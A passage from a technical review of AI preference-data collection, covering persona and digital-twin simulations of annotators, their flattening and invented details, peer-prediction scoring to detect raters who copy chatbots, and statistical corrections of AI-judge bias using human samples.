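Spoken reasons helped most, but they took about five times as long to collect as the page log. Adding the page log often made the predictions worse. The best combination the team recommends is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons. It correctly predicted 58.1% of harmlessness labels, 9.9 points more than the same model without personal data, and 55.8% of helpfulness labels, a gain of 5.8 points. Across all 64 combinations, the average gains were only 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. The team picked the best combination after seeing the results, so its advantage would probably shrink on new judgments.

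Some of the gain comes from information about the individual. When He and colleagues used another annotator's examples, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But they also compared their method with a simple rule that always predicts the person's most common label. The method was 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

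The method also did poorly when an annotator disagreed with the majority, which happened on just over a fifth of items. It predicted about 36% of these labels correctly. He and colleagues point out that a predictor that always follows the majority would get none right, but random guessing would get 33%.

Accuracy varied widely between people, from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. On helpfulness, accuracy was much lower for annotators who often chose "neutral" (a correlation of −0.89). Accuracy was also lower on both tasks for annotators who often disagreed with the others (−0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness). This is a problem for using personas to restore minority views, because the people whose views an AI judge is most likely to miss were also the hardest to simulate.

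The annotators did not judge the same pairs again later, so nobody knows how often they would have made the same choices. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, people's separate ratings matched their own direct choices only 60% of the time, so 58% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. The four models were also old by 2026, and newer ones might make better use of the examples.

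### Digital twins and their originals

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared twins with people on a much wider range of questions. The 1,784 people had each spent about two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The team put each person's answers into a model's prompt to create a twin. People and twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job.

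| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is defined as in the example above, so even random answers score 0.629. Twins based on people's full answers were not significantly more accurate than twins based on 14 demographic traits. The full answers did raise the correlation to 0.20, but that is still weak. The correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that do the same.

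The twins also fell short on the other two standards. Their average answers differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, significantly so for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers also varied less than people's. Peng and colleagues report that the twins' answers showed stereotyping and ideological biases, and were more rational than people's. DAPLab, a Columbia University group that worked on the twins, adds that richer descriptions shifted the simulated answers in a progressive direction. Adding detail to a persona can therefore make its answers less representative.

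A second large comparison is more favourable. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer question 1,052 US adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and repeated the test questions two weeks later. The revised study used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

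| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---:|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers sometimes divide a simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their answers when asked again. By that measure, the demographic personas score 76%, while giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. Together, the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency.

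Park and colleagues' result may differ from Peng and colleagues' partly because the survey questions were closer to the personal data. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people also discuss when they tell an interviewer about their lives. In games with real money, Park and colleagues' fullest personas did no better than demographic ones. The studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation isn't certain. If it is right, an interview about someone's life may not help much in predicting whether they like headings in career advice.

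The study's demographic personas gave answers that varied less than real people's. Using hours of combined interview and survey data closed only 57% of that gap.

People also find it hard to predict individuals. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models a person's past posts or conversations, or a fictional character's history, and had them pick the actual reply from four options. On a subset that people also tried, the human majority vote was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 was right 60% of the time. Models therefore fall short partly because a person's history reveals little about their next choice.

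### Flattened groups and invented details

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain why personas might misrepresent groups. Outsiders often write the text that names a group, while members seldom state their identity when they write about other things. A model that learns from such text may portray the group as outsiders see it. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours typical answers over unusual ones.

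One study compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The models' accounts of life in a group were often closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers, including in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. PERSONA's human check would miss this kind of error because its participants were also imitating others.

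The models' answers also varied less within each group than people's did on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five answer categories. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers matched the human range of meanings. Using a name typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" often brought the answers closer to what members of those groups said, but didn't eliminate the difference.

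The models date from 2023, though Park and colleagues found that demographic personas still vary too little with Claude Opus 5.5. The findings may also apply less to labelling than to opinions. Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase it positively, because identity made little difference to people's or models' answers. If preference labelling is similar, demographic personas may do little harm, but they would also add little to an ordinary AI judge.

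A model given a short description of a person may make up details that the description leaves out. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Another model checked 143,616 claims in the answers against the three facts. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims lacked adequate support. On average, 31% of claims were inventions and 11% were stereotypes. In a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with the checking model 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond what the facts supported.

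The tasks partly explain these rates. The apartment task had the highest rate, at 59%, compared with 27% for the gift, and nobody can describe an apartment from three facts about its owner's job and hobbies without inventing something. Sun and colleagues did not test preference labels, but a persona choosing between two answers to a career question would have a similar gap to fill if its description didn't mention how the person likes to receive advice. What the model assumed would also be harder to detect than an invented detail in an apartment description, because the only output would be a label of A or B.

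### When people help to build their own agent

Letting people correct their own persona seems like a good way to fix invented details. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tried this with 12 people in the UK, who each helped build an agent to represent them on home energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an interview, each participant corrected their description and compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own. If the answers differed too much, the description was revised and the agent answered again.

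Ten of the 12 participants later agreed strongly that their agent represented their preferences well. But when people and agents separately answered new scenarios, the match ranged from near-complete agreement to near-complete disagreement. People sometimes chose neither option, while the agents never did. The agents also gave strong answers more often and resembled one another more than the people did. In one scenario, the proposal was to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour.

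Participants had little chance to notice these problems. They had not seen the agents' answers to the new scenarios, and they had last seen their agent after fixing its mistakes. Each person saw only one agent, so nobody could see how alike the agents were. People also tend to accept flattering general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. Fell argues that taking part can therefore become an "overtrust engine", which increases confidence in an agent without a matching gain in its reliability.

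The study had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so it can't show that taking part caused the high trust. With only 12 participants, it also can't show how common the problem is. The most relevant finding for preference data is that some participants changed their minds after reading the agent's answer. One had opposed automatic control of appliances, then decided that they really objected to control by someone else. The agent may have helped this person work out what they thought. But once a person has moved towards the model's answer, their later agreement is no longer independent evidence that the model captured their preference.

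### Where personas are worth using

The case for personas is strongest where there would otherwise be no data. Some groups are too small or expensive to recruit for thousands of comparisons, and some material is too distressing to ask anyone to read. Personas can also help with pilot tests. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests using simulated participants to test how much a question's exact wording affects the answers. Errors matter less in a pilot, because real people will answer the final version. Despite their criticisms, Wang and colleagues accept that personas may be justified for pilots, or where studies with people would be unaffordable or distressing.

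Privacy is another argument for simulated personas, since a persona built from population statistics doesn't expose anyone's answers. But in Park and colleagues' study, the personas that did clearly better than guessing the most common answer needed extensive surveys or a two-hour interview. Fell withheld all survey, interview and agent data because of the risks to participants, who had included details about their health and past homelessness. A developer may therefore have to give up much of the privacy advantage to get a persona that resembles a particular person.

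*PLURAL* (2026) generates preference data from real people's survey answers. In a test for India, a model learned the country's values more effectively from this data than from data based on invented personas. The method still requires a survey of the people in question.

That dependence is the main objection to using personas for rare groups, because the harder a group is to recruit, the less developers can check its personas against real people. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing may work less well for underrepresented groups, and their personas cover only the United States. If a developer can find just 50 members of a group, the margin of error on an even split is about 14 percentage points, so a set of personas that was wrong by ten points would usually pass a test against those 50 people.

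Those 50 people could instead supply the labels. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins estimated an average about as accurately as a sample of ten people would. If the same held for a rare group, asking ten of its members would estimate its average preference about as well as using any number of twins, and those members could also say what the two responses had left out.

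## Statistical methods for finding and correcting model-made labels

Asking people instead of simulating them helps only if they judge for themselves. A developer who receives only clicks on A or B has little evidence that they did, because keystroke records help mainly with written answers. The developer can still examine the pattern of labels across raters and items. Disclosed AI labels are easier to handle because the developer knows which they are and can use a human sample to measure their bias.

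### Scoring raters against one another

Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring answers without an answer key. A rater scores well if their answers help predict what other raters said about the same items. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005 as a way to encourage honest reports.

Raters could easily exploit a score that only counts agreements. If 95% of the messages in a set are harmless, a rater who calls every message harmless without reading it will agree with a careful rater about 95% of the time. A version called correlated agreement therefore subtracts the rate at which one rater's answer on one item matches another rater's answer on a different item. The careless rater's answers match other people's just as often on different items as on the same item, so this rater scores zero.

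Raters who copy the same chatbot pass this check because their labels, like those of careful readers, match much more often on the same item than on different items. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the developer also label the items with a model, then compare raters only within groups of items that the model labelled alike. A copier gives the same answer throughout such a group, so their answer no longer helps predict other raters' answers.

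### A worked example with a copier

Ann, Ben and Cal judge the same 20 pairs of responses. Ann and Ben decide for themselves, while Cal copies a chatbot. The developer asks the same chatbot to judge the pairs, and it picks A on ten and B on the other ten. Where it picks A, Ann and Ben both choose A on seven pairs and both choose B on one. They split on the other two, with Ann choosing A on one and Ben choosing A on the other. Where the chatbot picks B, the counts are the same with A and B swapped.

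Any two of the three raters agree on 16 of the 20 pairs, a rate of 0.8. Each rater chooses A half the time, so two raters' answers on separately drawn random pairs would agree at a rate of 0.5. Every rater's plain score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the score doesn't distinguish Cal from the other two.

Now the developer looks only at the ten pairs where the chatbot picked A. Ann and Ben still agree on eight of them. If one pair were drawn from this group for Ann and another separately for Ben, their answers would agree at a rate of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so their score is 0.8 − 0.68 = 0.12. Cal always answers A here and Ann answers A on eight pairs, so they agree at a rate of 0.8 whether they judge the same pair or different ones, and their score is zero. The other ten pairs give the same results.

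The table gives each rater's average score over their peers. It also shows what happens if a fourth rater, Dee, copies the same chatbot.

| Raters | Plain, Cal copies | Conditional, Cal copies | Plain, Cal and Dee copy | Conditional, Cal and Dee copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ann and Ben | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Copiers | 0.30 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

With two copiers, the plain score favours copying because Cal and Dee always agree with each other. Conditioning on the chatbot's labels removes this advantage, but it also lowers Ann's and Ben's scores as honest peers become a smaller share of the group. If every rater copied, they would all score zero.

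### The guarantee and its assumptions

In Zhang and colleagues' model of crowdsourcing, a rater can form a judgment by careful work or get a cheap answer from a language model. The developer sees only what the rater submits, plus the developer's own model labels. The conditional score is based on how much two raters' labels have in common beyond those model labels:

I = Σ_z P(z) Σ_{a,b} |P(a,b | z) − P(a | z)P(b | z)|

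Here z is the model's label, and a and b are the two raters' labels. P(a,b | z) is how often the raters give an item labels a and b when the model's label is z. The product is how often they would do so if their answers were unrelated among items with that model label. For Ann and Ben, I is 0.24, which is twice their score because it includes the negative differences as well as the positive ones.

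The main guarantee covers raters who judge some items honestly and copy or answer at random on the rest. Their expected score is highest when they judge every item honestly, but only if two honest raters have more in common beyond the developer's labels than either two copiers or a copier and an honest rater do.

A rater could also combine their own opinion with a chatbot's answer. To deter every such strategy, the developer's labels would have to account for almost all the correlation between different copiers' labels, and between those labels and the right answers. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition generally fails. In the example, the chatbot gave Cal and the developer identical answers, but a real model's answers can vary between runs, and two runs can have something in common that a third doesn't capture.

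When the developer's labels came from a model the copiers used, the weaker condition held in all their tests except one on preference data. After conditioning on a third set of GPT-4 labels, two other GPT-4 sets had an I of 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two people. Copying could therefore score better than honest work if nearly everyone in a crowd copied GPT-4.

The model also assumes that each item has a right answer, which honest raters perceive imperfectly, and that raters are interchangeable. These assumptions suit factual questions better than matters of taste. If Ann's tastes are unusual, her disagreements with the chatbot won't match Ben's, and she can score zero despite judging every pair herself.

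### How well the score finds copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 10,461 comparisons of model responses. Two ordinary labellers and two experts, all from Prolific, had judged each one on a five-point scale. They also used 3,459 social media comments that MTurk workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic.

Neither dataset records who cheated, so the team treated the original workers as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied a model's answer on every item, some answered at random, and some gave the majority's answer 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the crowd.

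Each figure in the table is the probability, on the preference data, that a randomly chosen original worker scores above a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The reliability method, which dates from 1979, alternates between estimating the right labels and estimating how often each rater gets them right.

| Model that cheaters copied | Plain peer prediction | Reliability method | Conditional score |
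|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The conditional score was clearly better only against GPT-4. Against the other four models, which are weaker, a simpler method that needs no model labels did at least as well. The GPT-4 result probably matters more for current data, because raters now have access to much stronger chatbots. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds, the two older methods fell to about 0.4 against GPT-4, so they tended to rank honest workers below cheaters. The conditional score stayed at 0.77 or above in the other nine tenths.

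Even at 0.85, a cheater outscores an honest worker about one time in seven. Some original workers may also have copied, which would make the method look worse than it is. On the other hand, the simulated copiers used the same instructions as the developer and copied every item, whereas real raters might phrase their requests differently or copy only the tedious items. The test is therefore evidence that the method can detect consistent copying from a known model, but not yet that it can detect copying by actual raters.

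The method also requires several raters per item and a record of who gave each label. It could be used to check part of Community Alignment but not PRISM.

### Unknown chatbots and honest agreement

A developer seldom knows which chatbot a rater might use. Suppose Cal and Dee both copy a second chatbot, which matches the developer's on eight of every ten pairs in each group. Where it differs from the developer's chatbot is unrelated to where Ann and Ben do. Within a group, Cal and Dee always agree on the same pair and agree at a rate of 0.68 on pairs drawn separately, so they score 0.32 with each other. The copiers again score higher on average over all peers, at 0.11 compared with 0.04 for Ann and Ben.

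Zhang and colleagues suggest conditioning on several candidate models, one at a time, and keeping each rater's lowest score. This performed well when cheaters chose between two models and the developer had labels from both, but that setup doesn't cover cases where the developer's list omits the model a cheater used. They also argue that copying is less of a concern if every cheater uses a different model, because the labels would then look like outliers. This is only partly reassuring, since different models often make the same mistakes.

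Honest people who agree with the chatbot are a harder problem. If Ann had chosen as the chatbot did on all 20 pairs, her labels would be identical to Cal's and she would also score zero. Raters whose standards have been shaped by months of chatbot use could lose points in the same way. In the two-choice example, two raters who each match the model at a rate p within every group can score at most 2p(1 − p) with each other. This limit falls from 0.32 at p = 0.8 to 0.095 at p = 0.95. As models get better at predicting human choices, honest raters and copiers will become harder to tell apart.

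It is reasonable to recheck a low-scoring rater's work under supervision, but a low score alone is a poor reason to dismiss someone. Automatically removing low scorers would exclude honest people whose tastes are unusual or resemble the model's.

### Correcting disclosed AI labels

When AI labels are disclosed, the developer can measure their bias without working out which annotators copied from a model. A model labels every item, and people label a random sample of them. The developer averages the model's labels, then subtracts the average difference between the model's and people's labels on the sample. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

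Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons between a new assistant and an old one. The AI judge prefers the new assistant in 70% of them. On 500 comparisons chosen at random, the judge prefers it in 71% and people prefer it in 62%. The estimate of the human rate over all 10,000 is

0.70 − (0.71 − 0.62) = 0.61

This is slightly below the 0.62 in the human sample because the AI labels indicate that the 500 comparisons happened to favour the new assistant a little more than the rest did.

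The AI labels may add little precision. The 500 human labels alone have a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points. If the judge disagrees with people on 15% of items, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 3.4 points. The margin rises to 4.1 points at 22% disagreement, the rate for Lee and colleagues' judge on summaries, and to 4.8 points at 30%, which is worse than using the human labels alone. Giving the AI labels less weight can avoid this loss. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone only under some conditions.

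Developers can get by with even fewer human labels if they choose carefully which items people label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sends people more of the items whose human label is hard to predict. Items are still selected at random, and the developer knows each item's probability of selection. An item with a 10% chance counts ten times if a person labels it, which offsets the uneven selection. The correction then remains valid however poor the model judge is.

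On votes from Arena, this method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. Both figures are high partly because the developer can check the interval after every label and stop at any time. An ordinary 95% interval of that width, calculated once on an evenly split question, needs only about 385 human labels and no AI.

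### Why AI labels cannot reveal their own bias

Developers sometimes try to do without the human sample by adding a term for length or layout to the reward formula and estimating it from the AI comparisons. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that this doesn't work when every response has its own unknown quality.

Let θ be a response's quality, let x be 1 if it has headings and 0 if not, and let c be the AI judge's bias toward headings. The judge's choices depend only on differences in θ + cx between responses. Adding one point to the quality of every response with headings and subtracting one from c leaves the predicted choices unchanged. AI comparisons, however many there are, therefore cannot show whether headings make answers better or the judge merely favors them. In 48 sets of real judge comparisons, every value of c fitted the data equally well.

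Xu and colleagues suggest showing the judge the same content in two forms. For the career prompt, a developer could present the same five ideas with and without headings, which would directly measure the judge's preference for headings. Human labels would still be needed to show whether people share that preference, which determines whether it is a bias.

### Training on corrected labels

The correction so far gives an average, such as one assistant's win rate. Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to training an assistant. They start with the average penalty that direct preference optimization assigns on the AI-labelled pairs. On the human-labelled pairs, they calculate the penalty once with the AI labels and once with the human labels, then subtract the difference:

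corrected penalty = AI penalty on the AI-labelled pairs − (AI penalty − human penalty) on the human-labelled pairs

If a developer fitted one reward score to each assistant in the example, the AI labels alone would give a gap between the scores of ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85, while the corrected rate would give ln(0.61/0.39) ≈ 0.45. Pooling the 500 human labels with the AI labels would leave the gap close to 0.85, as the mixture formula implies.

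When the responses that people judged come from a different model than those in the AI-labelled set, Xia and colleagues give more weight to human-labelled pairs that the second model would have been more likely to generate. This can compensate for kinds of response that are rare in the human-labelled sample, but not for kinds that are absent.

They also prove a limit on how far the trained assistant's average reward can fall below the best achievable. One part of the limit shrinks as the number of AI labels grows. Another is proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. A third comes from errors in the weights. If the AI judge agrees with people more often, fewer human labels are needed to keep the second part equally small. However, a developer can't use the result to calculate how many labels to buy, because it leaves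 the constants unspecified.

A second version of the method drops the logistic formula and directly estimates how often people would prefer the new assistant's answers to the starting model's. Its remaining bias depends on the judge's error multiplied by the error in the weights, so the bias is small if either error is small. Xia and colleagues prove that no standard estimator is more precise when AI labels greatly outnumber human ones, but the proof assumes that the judge's estimates approach people's actual preferences as the data grow.

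For most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues made artificial "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random. They then restored the original labels on 20% of the pairs to serve as the human sample. The table gives win rates for the first method, at the lower temperature for summaries and dialogue.

| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All original labels |
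|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

The correction recovered most of the loss in all three tasks. But the flips were random, and a real judge's errors may be biased in one direction. The comparison also lacks an assistant trained only on the restored 20% of labels, so it is unclear how much the corrected AI labels contributed. For the film reviews, even the "human" labels came from GPT-4o-mini.

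A more realistic test used a weak model as the AI judge and a stronger one in place of people. The two agreed on only 62% of pairs. Correction raised the win rate in dialogue from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the stronger model supplied all the labels. The stronger model also judged the results, so the win rates measure how well correction recovered that model's preferences, rather than people's.

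The second version gained less. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, while an existing method with no correction reached 73.1%.

### What the human sample must be

All these corrections use the human sample as the standard, so the sample must represent the items the developer wants to correct. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by ten points on career questions and underrates them by ten on technical ones. A human sample split evenly between the two topics would show no average bias. But if 80% of the training pairs concern careers and the rest are technical, the judge overrates long answers by an average of six points across them.

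Du, Zhang and colleagues show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) that this can happen when a developer checks a judge on one set of comparisons and then selects the most informative pairs for training. Tests of corrections can miss the problem. For example, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reveals 5% to 40% of the human labels uniformly at random, so its samples are representative of the rest by design.

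The raters must also represent the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn, and the labels must be recent enough to reflect current standards. Frozen reference pairs can help check whether the labels still reflect those standards.

Above all, the human labels must reflect people's own judgments. If all the raters in the example had copied the AI judge, their labels would also favour the new assistant 71% of the time. The measured bias would be 0.71 − 0.71 = 0, so the estimate would stay at 0.70, nine points from the true value. Yet the margin of error would shrink from 3.4 points (at 15% disagreement) to about 0.9, because the two sets of labels would never differ.

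If raters copy a share λ of their labels from the judge, the measured bias is (1 − λ) × 0.09 on average, so the error in the corrected estimate is proportional to λ. At λ = 0.3, the corrected estimate is about 0.64 instead of 0.61. If the raters copied a different chatbot, the correction would move the estimate towards that chatbot's preferences.

Peer prediction isn't a safe way to remove suspected copiers before the correction, because it can also remove honest raters. Suppose nobody copied, but 30% of the labels came from honest raters who happened to have the same taste as the judge. Removing these raters would lower the human rate on the shared part from 0.62 to about 0.58, and the corrected estimate would be 0.57, four points too low.

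It is safer to prevent copying while collecting the sample, for instance by having people judge the pairs in a supervised room without their phones. The sample can be small enough to make this practical. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, 500 human labels cost $650. If close supervision raised the price tenfold, they would cost $6,500.
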